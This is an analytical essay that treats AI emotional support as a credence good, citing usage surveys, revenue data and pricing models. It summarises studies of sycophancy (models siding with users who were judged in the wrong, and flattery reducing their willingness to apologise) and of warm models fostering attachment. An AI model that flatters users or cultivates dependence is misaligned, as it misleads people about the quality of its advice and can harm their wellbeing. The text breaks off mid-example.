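# Emotional Support from AI as a Credence Good: Market Incentives and How to Align Them with Users' Welfare

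## What AI emotional support is and who pays for it

AI emotional support is comfort, companionship or counselling-like conversation from an AI system. People might use it to talk through a breakup, fill an empty evening, or calm down at night when no friends are awake. The system is now almost always a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to produce fluent replies. The company behind it, the provider, sets the price and controls the design, including how warm the replies are, how much the system remembers, and whether it ever suggests calling a friend instead.

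In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a simple program whose best-known script turned users' sentences back into questions, in the manner of a psychotherapist. Users confided in it anyway, which alarmed Weizenbaum, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining companion chatbot*. Chatbots' replies have since become far better, and supplying them has become a business.

### Three kinds of product

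A companion app offers a lasting relationship with an AI character. One of the oldest is Replika, launched in 2017 by Luka, whose founder had earlier trained a model on a dead friend's messages. Character.AI, which opened to the public in 2022, lets users write the characters themselves. By May 2026 it had over twenty million monthly users and more than eighteen million characters. Rijo describes the apps as usually built from a language model with three added layers: a description of the character, a store of memories about the user, and cues that make the output feel human. A Texas court filing from December 2024 lists such cues at Character.AI, including a typing indicator, an occasional "um" or "uh", and pauses like those of a person composing a message. These cues make the answers easier to mistake for a person's without improving them.

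General assistants are all-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Their makers did not originally design them for emotional support, but people use them for it. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, read Reddit discussions to find out why. Users mainly valued that chatbots are always available, do not judge, can be used anonymously, and ask for nothing in return. People who post on Reddit about their chatbots may not be typical users, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, so the study is better evidence of why people turn to chatbots than of how many share these reasons.

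Companies also sell chatbots as mental-health tools. According to Huang and colleagues, these typically follow a planned structure, with prompts for reflection, guided coping strategies, or exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that teaches people to notice and test unhelpful thoughts. Using one is more like taking a course than talking to ChatGPT, where the user decides where the conversation goes.

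The three overlap. In July 2025, for example, xAI added companion characters to its general assistant, Grok. Legislators have tried to define companion systems by what they do rather than what their marketing promises. California's law on companion chatbots, from October 2025, covers a system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. New York's law is narrower and covers a system that remembers past sessions, asks about emotions unprompted, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. Both laws exempt customer-service bots and systems marketed for efficiency. It is unclear whether they cover a general assistant that remembers past conversations well.

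Most people who use AI for social, emotional or entertainment purposes mainly use general assistants. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, asked 1,000 such American adults which chatbot they used most. ChatGPT was named by 54%, Gemini by 27% and Character.AI by 1%. These figures slightly understate the use of companion apps, because the question covered use for any purpose, and someone who mostly uses ChatGPT for work may use Character.AI in the evening. Character.AI had been used by 8% at some point in the previous six months.

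Companion apps also seem to retain their users. In *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market*, Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues (2025) examined 110 platforms using web-traffic data from early 2025. Visitors returned about 16 times a month to mixed-use companion sites, a group that includes Character.AI, but only two or three times a month to sites meant only for care. The exact numbers are unreliable because the data cover websites much better than phone apps, but the gap is large.

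### How many people use it

Estimates of how many people use AI for emotional support depend heavily on what surveys ask. Most ask whether a person has used AI for support at all, so they count someone whoKdid so once the same as someone who does so every night.

The clearest US figure for how many people use AI for emotional support is in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults. One in ten said they ever use AI chatbots "for emotional support or advice", and 4% said they use them for companionship. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) gives the share using chatbots for emotional support or advice by age, which is 20% among people aged 18 to 29, 13% among those aged 30 to 49, and 2% among those over 65.

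*The Rise of AI Companions* (Elon University, 2026), the main report on the survey by Rainie and Husser, gives a much higher figure of 27%, but its definition of an "AI companion user" is broad. The polling firm YouGov screened 4,031 adult internet users in May 2026 and counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including amusement. Two thirds of those who qualified had used AI to entertain themselves, while 32% had used it to discuss their feelings or things on their mind, and 20% for company when lonely. The last two groups are roughly 9% and 5% of online adults, very close to Pew's 10% and 4%, even though the two surveys worded their questions differently.

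Figures for young people are higher and vary more between surveys. Among American teenagers, 12% use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation, according to another Pew survey that Silberling (2026) covers in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, as Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. The 68% is a poor measure of emotional support because it covers advice of any kind. The 33% is far higher than the 7% of Americans aged 18 to 29 who Pew found use chatbots for companionship. Geography explains some of the gap, since young people in the United States, Canada and Britain showed the least interest in AI of any in Gallup's survey. The rest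 probably comes from wording and from how each pollster finds its respondents. Gallup also found that those who used AI as a companion were lonelier, but its researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness leads people to AI or the other way round.

The evidence on reliance is thinner than the evidence on use. *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn't noticed* (2025), a post from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, gives early results from a British survey of 750 people. Nearly 1 in 20, or fewer than forty people, said they relied on AI for emotional support. About 1 in 5 had at least once taken a chatbot's relationship or dating advice over that of a therapist or trusted friend, and 1 in 50 had chosen time with an AI companion over time with a real person. The reliance figure is only a rough indication, because it is based on so few people and the post doesn't describe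 how they were sampled.

The American data provide a crude check. Elon University asked the companion users in its survey how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. Of these users, 24% would miss it a lot, 40% a bit, and 36% not at all. Those who would miss it a lot make up 6% to 7% of online adults. Among all the companion users, 31% considered their AI a friend, and 11% would rather talk to AI than to friends or family. Missing something is not the same as relying on it, but both surveys suggest that roughly one adult in twenty is strongly attached, while about one in ten uses AI for support at all.

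None of these figures measures how many hours a week a person spends on AI support in particular, which would be the most useful number for judging whether people use too much of it.

### Who pays

Users, advertisers, employers and insurers pay for AI emotional support, and each way of paying rewards the provider for something different. Many companion apps charge a subscription, such as Character.AI's paid tier at $9.99 a month, but fewer than 5% of users across the category subscribe, according to research by the advertising-quality firm Deepsee.io that Rijo cites. Qian and colleagues found that some apps also sell in-app currencies, and premium tiers that unlock explicit content or unlimited messages. Advertising covers part of the cost of serving free users, and firms such as Kontext, which raised $10 million in April 2025, now place adverts inside conversations. Employers and insurers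 pay for some mental-health chatbots and offer them free to staff or members, so the user is not the customer.

Users spend modest sums on AI companion apps relative to the attention the subject gets. Rijo cites the app-data firm Appfigures, which counted 337 companion apps earning revenue in mid-2025. By July 2025, users had spent a total of $221 million on them across about 220 million downloads, or roughly a dollar per download. They spent $82 million of that in the first half of 2025, 64% more than in the same period a year earlier. The top 10% of apps took 89% of the money. For the first half of 2026, Rijo reports $162.8 million for romantic and adult apps alone, about double what the whole category took a year earlier. Rijo doesn't name the source of the 2026 figure, so the two half-years may not be strictly comparable.

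App spending leaves out the general assistants, where most users are. Qian and colleagues estimated the value of companion-like use of these assistants at between $164 million and $1.8 billion a year. The range is wide because nobody knows what share of assistant use counts. The share is 3.4% if it includes only the companionship, roleplay and emotional conversation that Anthropic identified among its own users, and 39.8% if it includes broader categories from an OpenAI study, such as small talk. Revenue data were also scarce, and the researchers found them for only 4.2% of romantic companion companies. Even with better data, there would be no principled way to divide a single ChatGPT subscription fee between uses such as spreadsheets and company.

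### The mechanic who also sells the repair

Surveys and revenue figures don't show whether people get the support they need. Economists have studied a version of this problem for decades, mostly in trades unrelated to AI, with car mechanics as the usual example.

Suppose a driver who knows nothing about cars takes a rattling car to a mechanic, who both diagnoses the fault and sells the repair. The mechanic could either tighten a clamp for $40 or fit a new exhaust for $600.

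If the clamp was loose and the mechanic fits a new exhaust, that is *overtreatment*, because the driver gets more than the fault required and the extra costs more than it is worth. If the exhaust has rusted through and the mechanic only tightens the clamp, that is *undertreatment*, because the repair does not meet the need, even if the rattle stops for a week. If the mechanic tightens the clamp but writes "new exhaust" on the bill, that is *overcharging*, or billing for more than the customer received.

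Drivers will usually discover undertreatment, because the exhaust eventually falls off. They can discover overcharging by looking under the car and finding the old exhaust still in place. Overtreatment is harder to detect, because the rattle is gone, the new part is really there, and the driver is satisfied. Economists call a purchase like this a credence good, because even afterwards the buyer has to trust that it was the right one.

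In AI support, overtreatment would be a companion app that keeps a lonely user talking for three hours a night when half an hour would have helped as much, and the extra time comes out of sleep and friendships. Undertreatment would be a general assistant that offers only sympathy to someone whose depression needs a doctor. Overcharging might be a paid tier that promises a more capable model but secretly runs a cheaper one. This is probably the smallest concern of the three, because few users pay anything.

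The analogy with a mechanic is loose in at least two places. A mechanic inspects one car at a time, while a provider designs a product for millions of people and need not look at any one of them. The bigger difference is that a car's fault exists independently of anything the mechanic says to the driver, whereas a chatbot's replies can change how lonely a person feels, how urgent a worry seems, and how much company seems normal to them.

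One in five of the companion users in the Elon University survey had used AI to assess whether their AI use was healthy or dependent. The assessment might well be honest, but users have good reason to ask what the provider earns from their continued use, since the company selling them emotional support can also influence how much support they think they need.

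## Can users judge the support they receive?

A provider's influence over its users would matter less if users could tell good support from bad, because they could leave a provider whose support was bad. Economists sort goods by when, if ever, a buyer can judge them. Sorting a chatbot's qualities the same way shows which failings users will notice and which ones a provider can leave in place without losing users.

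### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated goods that buyers can judge before they pay from goods that they can judge only by using them. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods in 1973. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, define the three classes roughly as follows:

- A *search good* is one whose qualities the buyer can learn by inspecting it before paying, such as clothes.
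- An *experience good* is one whose qualities the buyer learns only by buying or consuming it, such as wine.
- A *credence good* is one whose result the buyer can feel, without being able to judge whether this was the type or quality they needed. Car repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples.

Buyers of wine and car repairs both learn something about quality after the purchase, but wine drinkers learn more. A better wine gives more pleasure, so drinkers can judge its quality by how much they enjoy it. A repair only has to be sufficient, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer explain in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), so the clearest signal a driver can get is that the car still rattles, which means the repair was insufficient.

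Emotional support is hard to judge by its results. Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, points out that even a bad result can mislead. A wisdom tooth that was in perfect condition at the last check-up may start to ache, so the ache does not prove that the dentist neglected it. Moods have even more possible causes than toothaches, so neither a bad week nor a good week after a month of talking to a chatbot shows whether it helped.

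Some economists also use "credence good" for any good whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase. Dulleck and colleagues distinguish this sense from the mechanic's case, giving the examples of organic food, dolphin-friendly tuna and low-emission electricity. The tuna buyer knows what they want but can't tell, even after eating the tuna, whether they got it. We can call the problem facing the mechanic's customer a *hidden need* and the one facing the tuna buyer a *hidden quality*.

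People who turn to AI for support may not know whether they need comfort or a doctor. Even when they know what they want, such as an honest opinion or a company that keeps their conversations private, they may be unable to check that they got it.

Credence goods differ from the used cars in George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons". Akerlof's sellers know which cars are bad and the buyers don't, so buyers offer only an average price, owners of good cars refuse it, and mostly bad cars remain on sale. The buyer of a lemon usually finds out when the car breaks down, but the buyer of a credence good may never learn whether they needed it. Akerlof's seller also knows more about the car, while a mechanic selling repairs knows more about what the customer needs. Customers who fear being cheated may still stop buying repairs altogether, and the market then shrinks much as Akerlof described.

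Addictive goods are different again, because using one makes a person want more of it, and the person may fully understand this. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had formed romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. One woman said she had to put her phone in a drawer while studying to stop herself texting her companion. She knew what she needed without an expert telling her, but she had no easy way to stop. A product can be both addictive and a credence good, but the remedies differ, because better information does little for someone who is already well informed.

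### Three premises

The argument that AI emotional support is a credence good rests on three premises:

1. Users cannot tell what kind of support they need, or how much.
2. Users cannot tell afterwards whether the support helped.
3. The provider knows more about these things than the user does.

### Do users know what they need?

One objection to treating emotional support as a credence good is that adults know their own feelings, and a lonely person doesn't need an expert to tell them they are lonely. Dulleck and Kerschbamer accept that a customer who can make their own diagnosis may face no credence problem, and give the example of a patient with medical training. Everyone has some of this knowledge about their own sadness or boredom.

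Several of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed seem to have diagnosed their own needs quite well, and some noticed when they no longer needed a companion app. One man saw a therapist twice a week and used an app to calm down between sessions. A previous therapist had kept pressing unwanted advice on him, whereas the app just listened. Another man turned to a companion during his exams and lost interest when they ended. A woman who had started after a breakup deleted the app about two months later, when she was seeing more of her friends.

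People can know that they feel low without knowing what would help. Roth, Schwardmann and Tripodi (2024), in *Misperceived Effectiveness and the Demand for Psychotherapy*, recruited 1,843 Americans who had symptoms of depression and had never tried therapy. They asked some of them how many of 22 large clinical studies had found therapy effective against depression. All 22 had, but the average guess was 16.5, and nearly 95% guessed too low. Participants who had not seen the research findings also underestimated the share of patients who recovered with therapy in the largest of these studies, guessing 57% on average when the true figure was 77%.

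The researchers then tested whether these beliefs affected what people would pay. Each participant named the most they would pay for four weeks of online therapy, under rules that made it in their interest to answer honestly. People who had received no information offered $166 on average, and people who had learned of the 22 studies offered about $10 more. Compared with participants who had only stated a guess, those who saw the findings offered more almost entirely because of people who had started out more pessimistic than the median.

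These people were wrong about the remedy, which is the kind of mistake the first premise requires. The 77% does overstate what therapy achieved, since some of those patients would have recovered anyway, but the bigger problem for the premise is that all the participants were judging something they had never tried. People learn about an experience good by trying it, and Roth and colleagues cite a study in India, by Bhat and others, in which going through therapy made depressed people less pessimistic about it.

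Roth and colleagues didn't ask about AI, so their result applies to chatbots only by analogy. If the analogy holds, some depressed people will settle for a chatbot because they underrate therapy, and a pleasant conversation won't correct that belief. The premise that users can't judge the support they receive therefore looks sound for people with a serious problem who are choosing between kinds of help, but weak for someone who wants to complain about their boss.

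### Can users tell whether it helped?

Suppose a user has a bad day, talks to a chatbot for twenty minutes and feels better. It seems odd to ask whether the comfort "really" worked, as it would be with a hot bath. If feeling comforted is the whole good, AI support is an experience good and users are the best judges of it.

This objection holds for a lot of everyday use, but it holds less well when the user also wants something beyond comfort, such as good advice about a quarrel or a less lonely life. A person can then feel helped without being helped, and two sets of experiments have measured the difference.

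In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter users at the expense of good advice. They tested 11 models available in 2025 on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

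They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their own life and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to a preprint of the same work, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was instructed to treat them as the opposite.

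People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. They also rated the answers 9% better, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. The effects on judgement were larger in the other two experiments, in which people imagined themselves in a stranger's quarrel and read a single reply. When they wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

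Participants in the preprint described the chatbot as objective, fair or unbiased about equally often whether or not they had used the flattering version. They took flattery for an impartial opinion, so they had no reason to discount it. This makes the honesty of the advice a quality hidden from users.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the gap in ratings may come from people disliking a chatbot that called their behaviour immoral, even if the criticism was fair. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral version would have been hard to build because participants often read neutral replies as approval. In the live conversations, nobody had established who was at fault, and a person who apologises for something they didn't do is no better off. The imagined quarrels avoid this problem because Reddit users had already judged them. All three experiments measured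 intentions within minutes of the advice, and none tracked what happened to the friendships afterwards. They are good evidence that people mistake agreement for quality, but weaker evidence that this harms them.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people for longer. They recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the population, to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. By adjusting the model's internal activations, they made five versions, from cold and formal to extremely warm and eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned each person to one. They also randomised whether people talked about personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could draw on their earlier conversations.

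On scales of 0 to 100, people rated the warm versions 7 points more engaging and 5 points more likeable over the month, but the gap in engagement ratings shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Meanwhile, people grew more attached. Those with a warm version felt 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. They also expressed a stronger wish to seek out AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no such effect in a separate group tested a month later.

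Standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and wellbeing showed no difference between people who used the warm and cold versions of the AI. People who had talked about personal matters ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who had talked about politics.

Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", a pattern psychologists know from addiction. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The figures imply one extra person in that group for every 11 users who discussed personal matters with a warm version. The match with addiction is only partial, because higher doses of a drug usually deepen dependence, while attachment in the trial peaked at a moderate level of warmth and the warmest version put people off.

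The trial gives the second premise less support than it first seems to. After each session, people rated the warm versions of the AI no more helpful than the cold ones, and personal conversations about 4 points less helpful than political ones. The wellbeing questionnaires were consistent with these ratings. So when asked about helpfulness rather than charm, users were about right on average, but their wish to continue didn't follow their own judgement.

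These were averages over many people, though. No individual could feel a change of 0.06 standard deviations or compare the same month with and without the chatbot. Users can notice their mood just before and just after a conversation, and the warm versions did improve that slightly more. Only a comparison of hundreds of people could show that there was no gain after a month.

The trial also had no group that avoided AI entirely. Its sessions were short, so it provides little evidence about people who talk to an AI companion for hours. Other trials of heavy use and loneliness cover those people better.

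Most of the young adults whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed thought their AI relationship had done them good overall. One woman called hers a trial run for human relationships and said it gave her the confidence to make friends at college. Others said they had learned to talk about their emotions. One man stopped therapy and the anxiety medication he had relied on because his AI companion helped him cope. He says he is much better, and he may be right. But he can't know whether his anxiety would have faded anyway, and he no longer has a therapist who might notice if it came back.

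Another woman said her companion had eased her worries, but that she didn't know whether its answers were correct or "just the answer I wanted to hear". She was well aware that she had also skipped classes to talk to it. Bad advice that feels good is harder to detect than missed classes. The sixteen volunteers were recruited largely from online communities, so their accounts can't show how common any of this is, but they do show that the same user can see some harms clearly and have no way of checking for others.

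### Does the provider know better?

A chatbot provider has conversation logs and can test versions of its product against each other, but it doesn't examine each user the way a mechanic examines each car. Users know about their own marriage, sleep and childhood, while the provider knows only what they typed. On this view, the user is the better-informed party, and the third premise fails.

Providers seem no better able than users to judge how the product affects any single person, but they can learn its average effect, which users can't. In their preprint, Cheng and colleagues note that neither users nor developers can easily judge a single answer for flattery, because personal questions have no answer key. The rate of flattery is easy to measure, however, across 2,000 posts with a known verdict. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found one extra person in 11 drifting towards dependence. None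 of the 11 could tell whether they were the extra case, but a company with millions of users could run such a trial many times.

A drug manufacturer is therefore a closer comparison than a mechanic. It knows the trial results but has never met the patient. If it cheats, it does so in how it designs and describes the product for everyone, without needing to misdiagnose anyone. The formal model of an expert seller assumes that the seller diagnoses each customer, so anyone who borrows it has to allow for this difference.

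The third premise also needs weakening because a company that tracks only how often people return may know no more than its users about which version of its product helps them, even if it knows better than anyone which version brings them back. It could find out at modest cost, but it has a reason not to, since the answer might be unwelcome.

Users may overestimate how much the system knows about them. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people noticed when the model had access to their earlier conversations. But among people whose model had no such access, those with a warm version still found it 13 points more personalised than those with a cold one. The friendly manner made the model seem to know them, so they might easily mistake general advice for advice fitted to their own case.

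### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

The protests over OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o are a difficult case for the view that users can't judge AI support. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that had made the model too flattering. In August it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but so many users objected that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, over further protests.

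Huiqian Lai studied the #Keep4o campaign to keep the model. According to Chen and Hiniker's summary of the study, users who saw a model as a companion could experience its abrupt removal as betrayal, cruelty or even a death.

These users had good grounds for complaint. Many had used GPT-4o for months and then its replacement, for the same purposes in their own lives, so they could compare the two better than most consumers can compare products, and over a much longer period than participants in the sycophancy experiments had. Their loss was real whatever the model's merits, since people had built routines and attachments around it, and OpenAI changed the product without their agreement. The change did not show that they had been wrong to like the old model. Chen and Hiniker heard similar complaints about other systems. One woman said that even a minor technical glitch could be "a devastating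 blow" to her bond with her companion. She also described how painful it was when a chatbot whose safety rules discouraged romance gently refused her for days.

The experiments on sycophancy give some reason for caution. The flattering replies in the imagined quarrels came from a version of GPT-4o that predates the April 2025 update. People preferred those replies, trusted them more, and were more willing to come back for others. Flattery may also explain some of the affection for GPT-4o. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's sadness at parting from the AI rose in the last week, even though they felt less understood by it than at the start.

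The protests show that users can tell one model's manner from another's and care a great deal about the difference. They don't show whether GPT-4o was good for the people who missed it. People also grieve when a good therapist retires, so their grief doesn't show that the model was bad for them.

OpenAI could have learned more by withdrawing the model from randomly chosen groups of users at different times and asking everyone about their mood, sleep and friendships over the following months. That would have come close to showing whether the old model had been helping them. Users would still have had a fair claim to proper notice and a gradual change, whatever the result.

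### Which qualities users can judge

AI emotional support is a bundle of qualities, and only some of them are credence qualities.

| Quality | Can the user judge it? | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Price and availability | Yes, before or soon after starting | Search |
| Warmth, tone and relief on the day | Yes, by using it | Experience |
| Time lost from study, sleep or friends | Mostly, though stopping may be hard | Experience, possibly addictive |
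| Whether advice is honest and sound | Often not, because agreement feels like an outside opinion | Credence (hidden quality) |
| Effect on wellbeing over months | Hardly, without a comparison group | Credence (hidden quality) |
| Whether this is the right kind of help | Often not, in serious trouble | Credence (hidden need) |
| How much contact is enough | Partly, though use can increase the desire for more | Partly credence (hidden need) |
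| Privacy, and which model is answering | Rarely | Credence (hidden quality) |

The evidence is uneven. The entries on advice and wellbeing rest on experiments with chatbots, although the wellbeing trial lasted only a month. The entry on the right kind of help relies on evidence that people misjudge psychotherapy. The entry on privacy and models needs no experiment, because it follows from the fact that users can't see inside a provider's systems. For casual company, calling AI support a credence good adds little, and a user's own account of whether it is worth having should usually be enough.

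Users can reward only the qualities they notice, so a provider that makes its chatbot warmer will see higher ratings and more return visits, while one that makes its advice more honest may see its ratings fall. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour and found that it rose by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. They suggest this may be partly because developers train models on people's reactions to single conversations, where a warm manner appeals most. The typical 2025 model was already fairly close to the level of warmth at which attachment peaked in their trial.

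## How prices shape the honesty of an expert seller

Users cannot reward honesty they cannot see, but they can usually see what a provider charges, and sometimes that is enough to keep a seller honest. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, an expert seller who cares only about money treats every customer honestly under certain conditions, because the most profitable prices also leave the seller nothing to gain by cheating. AI emotional support breaks several of those conditions, and nobody has yet tested the model on it, so everything this section says about AI is an analogy.

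### The model

A buyer has a problem that is either minor or major. The buyer knows the odds but not which problem they have. A cheap treatment fixes only a minor problem, while an expensive one fixes both. Events then run in a fixed order:

1. The seller posts a price for each treatment.
2. The buyer looks at the prices and decides whether to visit the seller or stay away.
3. If the buyer comes, the seller diagnoses the problem without error.
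4. The seller supplies one of the two treatments and charges one of the two prices.

Dulleck and colleagues chose numbers for this model so that they could test it in a laboratory:

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the problem is major | h | 0.5 |
| Value to the buyer of a solved problem | v | 10 |
| Seller's cost for the cheap treatment | c | 2 |
| Seller's cost for the expensive treatment | C | 6 |
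| What each side gets if the buyer stays away | o | 1.6 |

An unsolved problem is worth nothing to the buyer, who still has to pay. Prices are whole numbers from 1 to 11. Buyers and sellers care only about their own average earnings, and each side knows this about the other.

Honest treatment costs the seller 4 on average, so a visit to an honest seller creates 10 − 4 = 6 for the two to share. If the buyer stays away, they have only 3.2 between them. Both can gain from trade if some pair of prices keeps the seller honest.

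### Why trade collapses without liability or verifiability

Suppose the seller can supply either treatment and charge either price. The seller's profit is the price charged minus the cost of the treatment supplied, so the seller always earns the most by supplying the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one.

A buyer who understands this expects a solution only half the time. If the price of the expensive treatment is P, the buyer's average gain from a visit is 0.5 × 10 − P, or 5 − P. Staying away is worth 1.6, so the highest whole-number price the buyer will accept is 3. At that price the seller earns 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 1.6 they get without any customers, so no trade takes place.

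Fractional prices would not help, because giving everyone the cheap treatment creates only 5 − 2 = 3 to share, less than the 3.2 the two sides have together if they don't trade.

A promise of honesty would not help either. Suppose the seller promises to provide whichever treatment the buyer needs at a price of 6. If the seller kept this promise, the buyer would gain 4 and the seller 2. But once the buyer has arrived, the seller can double their profit to 4 by always providing the cheap treatment. The buyer would then lose 1 on average, so a buyer who foresees this stays at home.

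The collapse depends on what each side gets by staying out of the market. If both got nothing, the buyer would pay up to 5 and the seller would give everyone the cheap treatment. Competition can also keep a dishonest market going. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) works through a case with four sellers and four buyers, using the same numbers except that a seller without customers earns nothing. The price falls to 3 and everyone trades, but no buyer with a major problem has it solved. The eight earn 12 in total, compared with 24 under honest treatment.

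A busy market is therefore no evidence that its sellers are honest. AI support is probably closer to a busy market than to a collapsed one, because chatbots are often free to try and many people already use them.

### Why liability leads to one price

If the law makes the seller liable for solving the buyer's problem, the seller can still choose which price to charge, and will charge everyone the higher one. Buyers expect this and ignore the lower price, so the seller in effect has a single *uniform price*.

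This gives the seller a reason to choose the right treatment, even though it may look like a licence to overcharge. The seller earns the same income whichever treatment they supply, so an unnecessary expensive treatment costs them 4 more without raising their income. They supply the cheap treatment for minor problems, and liability forces them to supply the expensive one for major problems.

A buyer who is sure of a solution gains 10 − P and will pay up to 8. At that price the seller earns 8 − 4 = 4 on average and the buyer gains 2. With four competing sellers, the price in Erlei and Meub's version falls to 5, so the seller earns 1 on average and the buyer gains 5, but the treatment stays the same.

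A uniform price works like insurance, because buyers with minor problems pay more than their treatment costs and buyers with major problems pay less. Dulleck and Kerschbamer compare it to American health maintenance organisations, which provide medical care for a fixed fee per member. These organisations also show why a fixed fee needs to be combined with liability for inadequate treatment. Patients have complained of getting cheap treatments when they needed expensive ones, and the organisations have sometimes obtained legal relief from liability.

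### Why verifiability leads to equal markups

Verifiability means that the buyer can check which treatment they received, though not whether they needed it. The seller then has to charge the price that matches the treatment, so overcharging is impossible. The seller can still supply the wrong treatment, and will choose whichever has the larger markup, meaning its price minus its cost. A buyer who knows the costs can therefore predict the seller's behaviour from the posted prices:

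| Posted prices | What the seller supplies | Highest price the buyer accepts | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger markup on the expensive treatment | Always the expensive treatment | 8 | 2 |
| Larger markup on the cheap treatment | Always the cheap treatment | 3 | 1 |
| Equal markups | Whatever the diagnosis calls for | 6 for the cheap treatment, 10 for the expensive one | 4 |

The buyer gains 2 in every row, so the seller keeps the rest of the value the trade creates. Honest treatment creates the most value because it wastes no money on unnecessary repairs and leaves no problem unsolved. The seller therefore posts prices of 6 and 10 and earns 4 from either treatment. The markups are equal, so P − C = p − c, where p is the price of the cheap treatment. Competition lowers the prices to 3 and 7, but the markups stay equal because buyers would leave a seller if they could tell from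 its prices that it intended to mistreat them.

A small change in price is enough to make the seller dishonest. If the expensive treatment cost the buyer 11 instead of 10, the seller would supply it to everyone, and at 9 the seller would supply it to nobody. Even at 10, the seller has no positive reason to be honest, since the seller earns the same from both treatments. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that a seller in this position does the right thing, and point out that slight guilt about mistreating customers would have the same effect.

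Buyers also have to know the seller's costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit is a very strong assumption. Erlei and Meub simulated these markets with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing both buyers and sellers. The AI buyers knew the costs but focused on low prices and ignored the markups, so sellers could exploit them. Human buyers and sellers in Dulleck and colleagues' experiment also gained little from verifiability, although liability helped them a great deal. Someone paying for a companion app is in a worse position than any of these buyers because they don't know what a month of conversation costs the provider.

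When buyers have both liability and verifiability, prices can be less exact. The seller cannot supply too little, so the prices only have to remove the temptation to supply too much. They do so whenever the markup on the cheap treatment is at least as large as the markup on the expensive one. With the laboratory numbers, prices of 6 and 10, 7 and 9, or 8 for both would work.

Taxi fares come close to this. The meter records the distance, and passengers pay only on arrival, so the main risk is that the driver takes a detour. A fixed charge at the start of each ride makes several short trips more attractive than one long one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that this works less well at quiet times. During the rush hour, a driver who takes a detour loses other passengers, but when nobody is waiting, the driver gives up almost nothing and earns money on every extra mile. Only a metered rate of zero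 would remove the temptation. A provider of AI support with spare computing capacity is in much the same position as a driver with no passengers waiting.

### What the result depends on

Dulleck and Kerschbamer's result needs the following conditions:

- Buyers are similar, with the same chance of a major problem and the same value for a solution.
- Buyers are committed, meaning that anyone who gets a diagnosis also accepts treatment from the same seller.
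- Either liability or verifiability holds, or both.

A seller with no competitors can use honest advice to divide the market. Suppose some buyers are much more likely than others to have a major problem. The seller can offer a careful diagnosis at a fairly high price, which attracts low-risk buyers, and the expensive treatment at a bargain price without an honest diagnosis, which attracts high-risk buyers. Low-risk buyers don't switch to the bargain because they would probably be paying for more than they need. Dulleck and Kerschbamer doubt that any industry works exactly like this, and in their model the practice disappears when sellers compete.

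Commitment matters most when sellers are liable and charge a uniform price. Suppose competition has brought that price down to 5. A rival then starts selling only the cheap treatment at 4 and sends everyone with a major problem elsewhere. Buyers will try the rival first, leaving the original sellers with the major problems. These cost 6 to treat, so the original sellers have to raise their price. Buyers with major problems now pay more and go through two diagnoses. According to Dulleck and Kerschbamer's formula, this can happen whenever a diagnosis costs the buyer less than (1 − h)(C − c), which is 2 with these numbers. Equal markups avoid this problem because each price already follows the cost of its treatment, so a rival can't profit by attracting only the buyers with minor problems.

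### An invented example for AI support

This example uses invented figures to show how different prices would affect a provider. Suppose a company sells AI emotional support that costs it 3 a month to provide. Some users need a short course of one month, and others need a long course of five months, which costs the company 15. Users can't tell how many months they need, but they can count the months they receive, so verifiability holds.

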